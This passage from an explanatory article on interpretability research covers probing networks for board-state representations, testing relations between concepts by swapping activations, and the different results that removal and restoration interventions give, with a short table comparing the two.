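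A network with a low score might still use the board state to choose its moves but fail to apply it when a few examples introduce a new task, much as language models had trouble using a layout later in a prompt. But networks with better scores on the probe did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which player has more pieces.

### Intervening on a relation

Most interventions change a single concept or component, which shows that it matters but not that the model uses its relation to other concepts. To test the relation, a researcher has to change it and predict the result. In the grid task, for example, one could swap the positions of "apple" and "sand" in the activations. If the model uses the layout, it should then follow "apple" with the neighbours of "sand". In a simpler, preliminary experiment, Park, Lee and colleagues found that changing the activations along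 the two main components affected the model's ability to choose valid words. Damaging any important part of a model could have that effect, but it is much less likely to produce the specific errors that a swap predicts.

An intervention that removes information can also give a different result from one that restores it. Suppose an answer depends on two components, and the researcher changes one at a time.

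| How the answer depends on the components | Removing one | Restoring one after both have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No effect | Full effect |
| Both are necessary | Full effect | No effect |

Removing components can make a relation look unused if the model has a duplicate of it, and restoring components can miss a relation that needs several of them. Researchers should therefore use both methods, and also change components together.

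Large changes to a model's activations can produce values that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may be irrelevant to its ordinary behaviour. To guard against this, researchers can keep each change within the range that real inputs produce and compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. They can also alter the input instead, as researchers did when they pasted a child onto a picture of a chair. The change then passes through the whole model, but it may also alter features they didn't intend to test.
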